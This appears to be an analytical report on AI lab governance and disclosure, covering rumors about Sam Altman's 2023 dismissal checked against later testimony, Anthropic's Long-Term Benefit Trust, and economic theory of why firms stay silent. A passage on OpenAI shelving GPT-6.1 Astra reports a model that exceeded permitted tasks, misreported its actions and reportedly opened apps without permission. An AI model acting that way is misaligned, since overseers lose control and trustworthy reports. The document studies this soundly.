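Toner gave one two months later. She said on a podcast that the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Most of the detail came from Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the charitable mission he had helped pay for. Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published parts of the depositions before the trial began in April 2026. In hers, McCauley confirmed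 that six incidents had contributed to the dismissal:

1. Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
2. He had said that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model.
3. He had not told the directors that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without that safety board's review.
4. He had not told them about ChatGPT before its release.
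5. He had falsely claimed that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board.
6. He had wrongly said that, according to the legal department, GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review.

The safety board in these incidents was a joint body of OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one of the three enhancements.

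Sutskever's testimony fairly directly answers Andreessen's question about what Sutskever had seen. It was mostly screenshots, and most or all of them came from Murati. He confirmed in his deposition of October 1, 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that he had used them in a 52-page memo to the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. A sudden discovery is unlikely to have been the trigger, because Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

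The table compares the main explanations with this evidence. TechCrunch collected theories that were already going around, so the ones listed under its name may have started elsewhere.

| Claim about the dismissal | First source | What later evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Altman hid a major business deal | TechCrunch, November 17 | Unsupported. None of McCauley's six incidents was a business deal. |
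| His personal investments caused a conflict | TechCrunch, November 17 | Partly right. Toner said he had not disclosed his financial stake in OpenAI's startup fund. |
| He put business growth ahead of safety | TechCrunch, November 17; De Vynck and colleagues, November 18 | Partly right. Four of the six incidents involved safety review or expertise, but the directors' main complaint was dishonesty. |
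| He hid financial losses | TechCrunch, November 17 | Contradicted by the WilmerHale review. |
| There was a security or safety emergency | TechCrunch, November 17 | Contradicted by the review. Directors described a long pattern of behavior. |
| He played down copyright liability | TechCrunch, November 17 | Unsupported. None of the six incidents involved copyright. |
| Murati led a coup | TechCrunch, November 17 | Partly right. She supplied much of the evidence, but the directors made the decision and she wanted Altman back. |
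| It was a personal matter | TechCrunch, November 17 | Unsupported. The directors' complaints were about his conduct at work. |
| His chip venture strained relations | Bloomberg, November 2023 | Unsettled. It was not one of the six incidents, but directors did worry about his outside interests. |
| Researchers' letter about Q* helped cause it | Reuters, November 22 | Unsupported. It was not one of the six incidents, and Sutskever's doubts were at least a year old. |
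| The board acted to stop a dangerous release | IBTimes UK, November 2023 | Contradicted by the review. The releases that McCauley complained about had already happened. |

None of these eleven claims was right as people told it. Three were partly right, three conflict with the evidence, four have no support and one remains unsettled. The claims about Altman's relations with the board and his executives were more accurate than those about a hidden event. Reuters' sources apparently had inside knowledge, but that did not make them reliable about the directors' motives. The researchers may well have written a letter, but only the directors could say with much authority whether it influenced them.

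The directors' statement was more accurate than any of the rumors, so people who took it literally came closer to the truth than those who looked for a secret behind it. WilmerHale concluded that the statement correctly described the directors' decision and reasons. On the first day, TechCrunch had interpreted "not consistently candid" as a polite way of saying that Altman had lied, which is very close to what Sutskever's memo alleged. But the statement gave no examples, so readers could not tell whether the directors meant a minor omission or a catastrophe, and it did little to reduce the ambiguity that feeds rumors.

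Some important events did not appear among the popular theories. TechCrunch's list did not mention skipped safety reviews or the joint safety board, which were at the center of several complaints. It also did not include the possibility that OpenAI's directors would discuss a merger with Anthropic, its rival, the weekend after they dismissed Altman. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were more supportive, and that the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

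### How far to trust the later accounts

The WilmerHale summary says that product safety did not motivate the directors, yet four of the six incidents in McCauley's testimony concerned safety review or safety expertise. These accounts appear to conflict, but both can be true. The directors do not seem to have believed that a particular product was about to cause a disaster. They believed that Altman had misinformed them about whether products had passed review, which meant they could not rely on him to tell them about a real danger. "A breakdown in trust" is a fair description of that, but it omits what matters most for oversight, which is that the distrust extended to information about safety. Someone who read only the summary would probably conclude, mistakenly, that the dispute had little to do with safety.

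The two sources also have different weaknesses. The review drew on far more documents than any witness could have seen, but OpenAI commissioned it and decided what to publish. McCauley said in her deposition that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had proposed him as a director. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the investigators had not told the public what really happened, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field). But Zilis was a witness for Musk, who by then ran a competing AI company.

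The testimony against Altman came from people who had fallen out with him, and part of it was secondhand. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked Murati's claims with the others involved and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

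Even so, the witnesses all questioned Altman's honesty. Toner told the court there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, Newsday reported, and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley also spoke of lies and resistance to oversight, Piedmont Exedra reported. Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). This testimony is good evidence that distrust of Altman was the real reason for his dismissal, though it doesn't prove every allegation against him.

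The trial did not settle whether Altman misled his directors in 2023. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but those claims were about the company's charitable mission. People were still interested in the subject that spring. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discussed a 16,000-word New Yorker article whose title included the question of whether Altman could be trusted.

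### What the silence cost the board

The directors' failure to explain themselves also confused people who might have supported them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about the supposed lack of candor, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman said the board had given him little justification either. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, yet she wanted him back and said the board's process was neither trustworthy nor transparent.

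Staff heard other people's explanations instead. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". More than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Within five days the board had agreed to bring Altman back, and McCauley and Toner left the board.

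The board's silence was probably only part of the reason employees sided with Altman. They also had money at stake, many of them liked him, and executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without him. The directors already had a 52-page memo they could have used to explain their decision in detail. An explanation might not have saved the board, but it would have given employees a reason to consider the directors' side before choosing Altman's.

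### The model that OpenAI shelved in 2026

When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it gave the kind of concrete detail that the 2023 statement lacked. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, announced the decision and gave a reason under her own name. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether it stayed within the tasks it had permission to do, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

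Some press coverage went further than Jain's account. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) drew on a Wall Street Journal story and put "cheated" and "accessed apps without permission" in the headline. It attributed its summary of the model's behavior to unspecified "reports". Going beyond an assigned task could include opening an app without permission, but "cheated" does not obviously match either evaluation Jain described. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relied on the New York Times and still used "reportedly" the morning after Ray published OpenAI's confirmation.

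These articles made the stated reason sound more alarming, but they did not replace it with a different one. By contrast, TechCrunch published eight theories about Altman's dismissal on the day it happened. OpenAI's explanation probably helped limit speculation, but a cancelled product launch would have caused less speculation than the sudden removal of a famous chief executive even if OpenAI had said nothing.

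People still had to guess how badly the model had failed. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deception, so outsiders had no published standard to judge the model against. OpenAI had been more specific about an earlier Astra model in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a level defined in the framework, and would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI later said that one pause in training lasted two weeks and that it restarted a larger training run on August 28.

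Jain's explanation also did not identify who had stopped GPT-6.1, so people who praised OpenAI's restraint and people who suspected it had acted only under pressure were both guessing.

Fortune (2026) reported on September 1 that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company had not publicly named, had played a key part in the break-in at Hugging Face. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, a deceptive model, four weeks later, readers could easily have assumed that it was the same one. It probably was not, because OpenAI had deactivated the unnamed model while it still planned to release GPT-6.1 in October.

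## What did outsiders infer about Anthropic's trust while its terms were unpublished?

Guesses about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are easier to check than those about DeepMind's ethics board, because the trust's terms became public in stages. Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 but kept its legal agreement private, so for three years outsiders had to infer how much power the trustees had. In October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, and securities law required it to disclose much more about who controls it.

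### The trust as Anthropic announced it

The trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. A special class of stock, Class T, lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said the number of these directors would grow over time and as the company raised more money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's outside lawyers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives the steps as one director out of five at first, then two, then three.

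Directors normally answer only to stockholders, who can elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic argued that this suits AI badly because the technology could greatly harm people who are neither investors nor customers. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic could already let its directors weigh such harms against profit, but that did not make them answerable to the public. The trustees were there to fill this gap. Anthropic's example of their role was making sure that the company's leaders had reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, instead of putting being first above everything else. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily business.

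Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic must also notify them of certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement, though Anthropic expected most changes to have it. Anthropic called this power a "failsafe" and justified it by saying the trust was an experiment. The required majority would rise as the trustees gained power. The lawyers added that the failsafe protected stockholders' interests. Neither account gave the required percentage.

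If 55 percent of the votes were enough to strip the trustees of their powers, a few large investors could do so as soon as the trustees got in the way of a profitable release. If it took 90 percent, anyone with slightly more than 10 percent could prevent it.

### An argument from silence

Anthropic had not published the percentage of stock needed to overrule its trust. AI Lab Watch's 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that everything Anthropic had published was compatible with a trust that stockholders could overrule whenever they disliked its choices. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough stock to reach a supermajority easily. They wouldn't even have to use this power, since trustees who knew about it might avoid provoking them.

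AI Lab Watch argued that Anthropic knew outsiders needed the details to judge the trust and could easily have published a few percentages. AI Lab Watch could think of only one likely reason Anthropic hadn't, which was that the terms were weak and would make the company look bad.

Other gaps added to the suspicion. The lawyers had written that the company, and groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough, could "enforce" the trust, but the post said it was unclear what this meant. The news site Vox had reported that the trust would elect a director in the fall of 2023, but Anthropic had not said whether it did, or who the trustees now were. The post asked Anthropic to publish the agreement, or at least to let an auditor read it and report back, but did not ask for the trust to have unlimited power.

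The argument is an informal version of an economic theory that silence signals bad news, and its force depends on how often a company with strong terms would also stay silent. Suppose a reader initially thinks weak and strong terms are equally likely, and that a company with weak terms would stay silent nine times in ten. If a company with strong terms would stay silent only one time in ten, silence raises the probability of weak terms from 50 to 90 percent. If such a company would stay silent six times in ten, the probability rises only to 60 percent.

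### Other reasons to stay silent

Readers who replied to the post suggested several such reasons. One thought the terms might be strong, and that Anthropic feared looking vulnerable to the kind of chaos that followed Altman's dismissal at OpenAI. Secrecy would then protect its reputation with investors and staff, who might worry about a trust that could upset the company's plans. Others replied that major investors would already know the terms, and that Anthropic sometimes boasted about the trust's independence. These replies weaken the explanation but don't rule it out, because employees and smaller investors may have known much less than Amazon or Google.

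The enforcement clause may also have been routine. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees misbehave. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which has a goal instead of beneficiaries, so its agreement must give someone else that right. The minimum holding period for stock might deter a corporate raider who wanted to buy in, abandon the safety commitments and sell at a profit. But the commenter who explained this could not tell whether the right to enforce the trust included a right to dissolve it.

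Another critic agreed that Anthropic should publish more but thought "powerless" was a huge overstatement. A US president's veto is a real power even though Congress can override it. The critic would have called the trust powerless only if investors could easily stop it from doing its job, for instance by a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5 percent. The reply was that OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. The two sides mostly disagreed about whether to judge a body by its legal rights or by what it can do when powerful people resist.

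Anthropic's silence may also have been a habit. One commenter who had often asked for clarification of its commitments said that employees could not say anything that might be taken as an official answer, and referred him to the company's publications. This resembles the strict no-comment policy DiFonzo described, but it doesn't explain why the original announcement left out the percentage.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, came closest to replying. He told the post's author that he expected the company to publish more about its governance, but he did not give the missing number.

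### What the certificates showed

Delaware companies must file a certificate of incorporation with the state, and anyone can order a copy. Outsiders could therefore learn some of the trust's terms from Anthropic's certificate before the company published the trust agreement. An automated fact check in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* found that the threshold for changing the trust depended on the date. Before November 2024, stockholders could use either of two routes, one of which required 75 percent. After that, the general threshold rose to 85 percent, and the 75 percent figure applied only to voting common stock held by the founders.

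These thresholds are well above a simple majority. At 85 percent, stockholders with just over 15 percent of the votes could block a change. The increase matches Anthropic's 2023 statement that the threshold would rise. The separate condition for the founders' stock suggests that critics should have paid as much attention to the founders as to Amazon and Google.

Anthropic amended the certificate again in September 2026. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found nothing in the new version that would let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. Any override, loops concluded, must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. This seems to conflict with the earlier thresholds unless Anthropic had since moved them out of the certificate,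 and it left outsiders unsure which percentage still applied.

The certificate also mentioned a private "Voting Agreement" that the trust had apparently signed, and loops thought it might oblige the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways.

By then the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, a majority. It had filled only three, with the Netflix cofounder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. A fourth director, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May. That left the trust's appointees with three of the six occupied seats, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could generally break a tie.

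Outsiders could not easily tell even which directors the trust had appointed. Anthropic had announced that the trust appointed Narasimhan, but loops had to work out by elimination that it had also appointed Liddell.

The Wall Street Journal reported on the trust just before Anthropic filed its share prospectus. Theo Francis's report, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described an opaque trust with enormous influence and undisclosed terms, and said it could block important decisions. As loops read the certificate, the trust's power was less direct. Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trust could then try to stop them through the directors it had appointed.

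### What the prospectus disclosed

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies submit before they sell shares to the public. The filing confirmed that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which draws on the filing's final version from November, reports that the trust elects four of seven directors. The trust has held this right since February 2026, ahead of the deadline Anthropic set itself in 2023. One of the four seats requires an additional approval.

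Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. One of the five positions was vacant. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. So a founder hears about new trustees before they take office, although the right to notice doesn't give her a veto.

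The seven founders control the other three seats. A company they own together holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general stockholder matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two limits on this power. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share also disappears if the number of founders still at the company stays below three for 90 days. Anthropic warns buyers of ordinary shares that, until then, they generally can't affect the outcome of a vote.

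This arrangement leaked about a month before the filing. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* cited people familiar with the plans, who correctly said the founders would get voting control over most corporate matters.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters and pay nothing. Employees who go to work for a rival lose these shares. The big outside investors have very little say. Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock after the share sale and Google 13.4 percent, but Zinner notes that both hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters.

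The people who can overrule the trust are therefore mostly the people it oversees. That may protect it from investors who want faster profits, but less so in a dispute between the trustees and the founders. Employees could refuse to go along with the founders, and some joined Anthropic because they care about safety. But most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the directors in 2023.

KSL reports that after Anthropic's founders have left, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. If someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

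Anthropic published the trust agreement with its prospectus. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviews the 33 documents attached to the filing and lists the trust and founder agreements as exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. The heavy redactions he describes are in commercial contracts, where Anthropic removed details such as chip prices. His list has no document called the Voting Agreement, but it includes a stockholders' agreement that may have replaced it.

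### How the guesses turned out

| Inference | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large outside investors could easily override the trust | AI Lab Watch | Wrong by November 2026. Amazon's and Google's shares have no general vote. |
| The trust may be powerless | AI Lab Watch | Wrong in the plain sense of the word. It can elect four of seven directors. |
| Anthropic stayed silent because the terms were weak | AI Lab Watch | Open. The threshold was high, but the company's motive is unknown. |
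| A simple majority of stockholders could not override the trust | A commenter on the post | Right. The general threshold rose to 85 percent. |
| Anthropic stayed silent because strong terms would worry investors | A commenter on the post | Open. Investors did buy the shares once the terms were public. |
| A right to enforce the trust might include a right to dissolve it | A commenter on the post | Open. The answer depends on the wording of the filed agreement. |
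| Anthropic would publish more about its governance | Hatfield-Dodds | Right, but it took about two years. |
| The trust agreement might come out with the share sale | loops | Right. |
| A private agreement might limit the trust's choice of directors | loops | Open. One of the four seats does need an extra approval. |
| The founders would get voting control | The Information | Right. They have 50.1 percent of the general vote. |
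| The trust can block important decisions | The Wall Street Journal, in Bilanz | Open. Its clearest power is over who sits on the board. |

Four of the eleven inferences were right, two were wrong and five remain open. The leak about the founders' shares came from people with inside knowledge of a concrete plan, and workplace research suggests that this kind of rumor will be accurate. The two claims about motive are still unresolved, even though Anthropic has since published hundreds of pages about itself.

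AI Lab Watch most wanted to know the threshold percentage, and suspected from Anthropic's silence that it was embarrassing. The threshold was 85 percent, which would have been good publicity for Anthropic, yet the company left outsiders to find it in a state filing. Some companies evidently keep quiet about terms that would help their reputation, so silence is weaker evidence of bad terms than AI Lab Watch took it to be.

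Anthropic rewrote its certificate in September 2026 and adopted another charter for the share sale, so the documents of late 2026 can't prove what the trust agreement contained in 2024. The critics may have been closer to the truth about the earlier version than the table suggests. Investors' calm reaction is also weak evidence about earlier years. They bought about $81 billion of stock in the public offering with the trust's powers disclosed, but Anthropic was by then far larger than in 2023, when it might have had more trouble reassuring them.

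Secrecy also led critics to worry about Amazon and Google rather than the founders, who, with the employees' help, ended up with the power to overrule the trust. Speculation about DeepMind's ethics board similarly overlooked founders.

### Who has the last word on a dangerous model?

The prospectus mentions several parties that might be able to stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL. Both appear to be the trust's appointees. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such a decision. If the full board has no clear mandate, its committee may not have one either. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has written authority to stop such a release.

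*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that in the filing, Anthropic denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy. It is unclear whether releasing a risky model counts as day-to-day management. Anthropic releases models often enough for it to look like ordinary business, but in 2023 the company gave extreme events as the main reason for having a trust.

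Directors who did get to decide would have a lot of freedom. Experts told the Associated Press that the filing gives the company wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come when that benefit becomes costly.

Much depends on the trustees' judgment. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Only one of the first five trustees remains, the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other three current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and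 none of the four is known mainly for AI safety research.

The trustees' clearest remedy is to replace directors who make bad safety decisions. That gives directors a reason to be careful, but it works slowly. Customers could have been using a dangerous model for weeks by the time the trustees had learned of its release, agreed that it was a mistake and found new directors.

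## Why do labs not disclose everything voluntarily?

According to economic theory, Anthropic should have publicized its trust's 85 percent threshold. A company with good news should publish it, and companies with middling news should then have to publish theirs to avoid looking worse than they are. Economists call this process unraveling. If it worked for AI labs, they would disclose almost everything about how they govern safety without any law requiring it.

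### How unraveling works

Suppose five labs have safety governance worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, with 5 the best. Each lab knows its own score. The public knows only that each lab is equally likely to have any of the five scores. A lab can publish its true score or say nothing, and it wants the public to rate it as highly as possible.

At first, people assume a silent lab has the average score, 3. Labs 4 and 5 gain by publishing, so they do. Only labs 1, 2 and 3 are still silent, so people lower their rating of a silent lab to 2. Lab 3 now gains by publishing. Once it does, the rating falls to 1.5, so lab 2 publishes too. Any lab that is still silent must be lab 1, which gets a rating of 1 whether or not it publishes.

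Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, trace this argument to papers by Sanford Grossman, Paul Milgrom and other economists between 1978 and 1981. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The lab can prove what it publishes, and cannot lie.
2. Publishing costs little or nothing.
3. The audience knows that the lab has the information.
4. The audience infers from silence that the information is bad.

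The assumption that labs can prove what they disclose holds for only some governance facts. Anyone can check a voting threshold in a certificate filed with the state of Delaware. Proving that committee members feel free to block a profitable launch is much harder, so a lab with an independent committee can't easily set itself apart from a lab that only claims to have one. Unraveling should therefore work better for formal rules than for how people apply them.

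### When publishing has a cost

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unraveling stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose publishing lowers each lab's payoff by 1.2 points. Lab 5 nets 3.8 by publishing, which beats the 3 it would get by staying silent. Lab 4 would net only 2.8, so it waits. Once lab 5 has published, silence is worth only 2.5 to the remaining labs, so lab 4 publishes too. Silence is then worth 2. Lab 3 would net only 1.8 by publishing, so it stays silent and the unraveling stops.

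Costs can keep a decent lab quiet even when nobody is naive. In this example, people correctly rate the silent labs at 2 on average, but lab 3 is better than that and has nothing embarrassing to hide.

AI companies usually say that disclosure would harm their competitive position or their security. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information. Google told the researchers that exact figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 items with the same sentence, saying the information was proprietary. These reasons justify secrecy about training data and computing power better than they justify secrecy about who sits on a committee.

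Disclosing how a lab is governed can also cause it problems. Naming the members of an advisory body can provoke protests, as it did with Google's advisory council in 2019. Precise promises are also easier to break than vague ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework.

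Disclosure can also lead people to expect more of it. Jin and colleagues describe a model by Michael Grubb in which a company withholds good news because publishing it would make later silence harder to explain. OpenAI explained why it shelved GPT-6.1, so people will probably wonder more if it shelves another model without explanation.

The five-lab example also assumes that everyone agrees on which governance is better. But someone worried about catastrophic risk may rate a powerful trust a 5, while an investor may rate it a 2. This is why one reader of AI Lab Watch's post thought Anthropic might be hiding strong terms.

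### When there may be nothing to publish

Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that silence can also survive if people aren't sure that a company has the information. Suppose that half of all labs have no verifiable fact to publish, and that people rate these labs at the average, 3. Labs 4 and 5 publish if they can. The silent group now contains labs 1, 2 and 3 and all the labs with nothing to publish, and its average is 2.63. Lab 3 is above that average, so it publishes too, which lowers the average to 2.57. Labs 1 and 2 stay silent because people would rate them lower if they published.

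This exception fits some governance facts poorly. A lab can't plausibly claim not to know who sits on its safety committee. But it may never have settled who has the final say if its directors and chief executive disagree about a release, and outsiders who find nothing in writing can't tell whether the rule is secret or doesn't exist. A missing rule is bad news in itself, so people should rate such a lab below 3. If they did, labs would gain less from silence and more of them would publish.

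Companies can also avoid having information to disclose. Jin and colleagues mention work by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite on sellers who avoid testing their products so that nobody can demand the results. Executives who never write down who has the final say over a dangerous model similarly benefit from having no record to hand over, whether or not that is their intent.

Unlike the people in Dye's model, the public often doesn't know what to ask. Before the 2019 report of a legal agreement behind DeepMind's ethics board, hardly anyone outside the company could have faulted it for not disclosing the agreement.

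### When people take silence at face value

Unraveling also fails if enough people don't draw the inference. Suppose 60 percent of the audience treats silence as uninformative and rates a silent lab 3, while 40 percent draws the inference and rates it 1. A silent lab then gets an average rating of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. Lab 2 would get only 2 by publishing, so it stays silent. If the skeptics notice this and raise their rating of silent labs to 1.5, lab 2 benefits even more from silence.

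With these numbers, lab 2 gains from silence whenever more than half of the audience is naive. Lab 3 never gains, because even the most naive reader rates silence at no more than 3. Naive audiences can explain why labs with below-average governance stay quiet, but not why a lab would conceal something good. Disclosure costs better explain Anthropic's silence about its 85 percent threshold, unless the company didn't think to disclose it.

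### An experiment with secret numbers

Jin and colleagues tested the theory on 324 people, mostly undergraduates, at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired the participants anonymously and gave one member of each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. All five numbers were equally likely, and everyone knew it. The sender could report the exact number or stay silent, but could not lie. The other member, the receiver, then guessed the number in steps of one half. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth.

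Under these rules, disclosure was free and provable, and receivers knew that the sender had a number. The only open question was whether receivers would draw the right conclusion from silence. If they did, senders would report every number from 2 upward, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender reported nothing.

The experiment had three versions. In one, participants kept the same role and got no feedback on their guesses. In another, they switched roles at random, again without feedback. In the last, they switched roles and saw the true number after every round.

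| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Switching roles, no feedback | Switching roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number withheld | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
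| Average over-guess | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

Unraveling was mostly complete. Senders almost always reported a 4 or a 5, and usually a 3, but without feedback fewer than half reported a 2. Withholding a 2 benefited them, because receivers guessed more than 2.2 on average when a sender stayed silent. Senders understood this, and when asked afterwards what receivers had guessed after silence, they gave averages close to the true ones.

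Receivers understood senders less well. Without feedback, they thought that senders had reported a 2 only about 27 percent of the time, when the true figure was over 40 percent. They therefore overestimated how many silent senders had a 2 and underestimated how many had a 1. Separate estimates of each receiver's beliefs showed that most were either almost fully skeptical or almost fully naive. This is closer to the 60–40 split in the five-lab example than to a crowd in which everyone is slightly too trusting.

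In a final task that paid ten times as much, receivers still lost about the same share of their possible earnings. Another 84 people made the same kind of mistake when they played with numbers from 1 to 10 instead of a five-point scale.

Feedback helped, but slowly. In the first 15 rounds with feedback, receivers guessed 0.30 too high after silence. In the last 15, they guessed 0.03 too high, while people who switched roles without feedback still guessed 0.42 too high. By then, the average guess after silence among receivers with feedback had fallen to 1.5, so a sender no longer gained by hiding a 2.

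People who judge AI labs rarely make 45 such judgments in quick succession and see the answer each time. Anthropic's trust agreement came out three years after the company announced the trust, and DeepMind's has never come out. But some of the people labs care about are much more suspicious than undergraduates playing for about $27. AI Lab Watch, for example, read Anthropic's silence nearly as harshly as the theory predicts. Whether a lab discloses depends on which audience matters more to it, and a lab that mainly wants to impress ordinary customers can probably accept disappointing the skeptics.

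The researchers also tried a simpler remedy. After the 45 rounds, they showed some participants how often senders had reported and withheld each number. In an early account on VoxEU, they wrote that this improved guesses, and they recommended it to policymakers. Their 2018 revision, the source of the results given here, found no significant change over the next five rounds. Telling the public that most labs withhold their less favorable facts may therefore do little to make people suspicious when a particular lab is silent.

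### Restaurants and films

Studies of real markets suggest the same thing, but their results have more possible explanations. Some cities send restaurants a hygiene scorecard that the owner may hang on the door, which makes the grade easy to disclose and verify. Jin and colleagues report that many restaurants still didn't post their grades until the law required it. Diners may not have suspected a bad grade when they saw no scorecard, or they may not have known that the restaurant had a grade at all.

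Film distributors sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo found that distributors did this with their weaker films, and that moviegoers did not fully take this into account. Moviegoers find out how good a film is within a couple of hours, but they see a different film each time, so they may find it hard to notice the pattern.

### Which governance facts do AI companies publish?

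Nobody can test unraveling on AI labs directly, because that would require knowing how good the labs that don't disclose are. But three scorecards show what companies publish. If unraveling were happening, companies would publish flattering facts before awkward ones, and the better companies would keep trying to distinguish themselves from the rest.

Labs are more willing to publish facts that flatter them. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies they studied published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. They point out that good capability scores help to sell a model, and that risk results could help someone sue the company.

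Few of the 100 items in the Foundation Model Transparency Index concern governance. Seven of the 13 companies it covers disclosed the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risk too high, but only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer, none of them a frontier lab, disclosed how they organize the staff who develop and release their main model. An organization chart might help a rival poach staff, but it would be little use to someone trying to steal a model.

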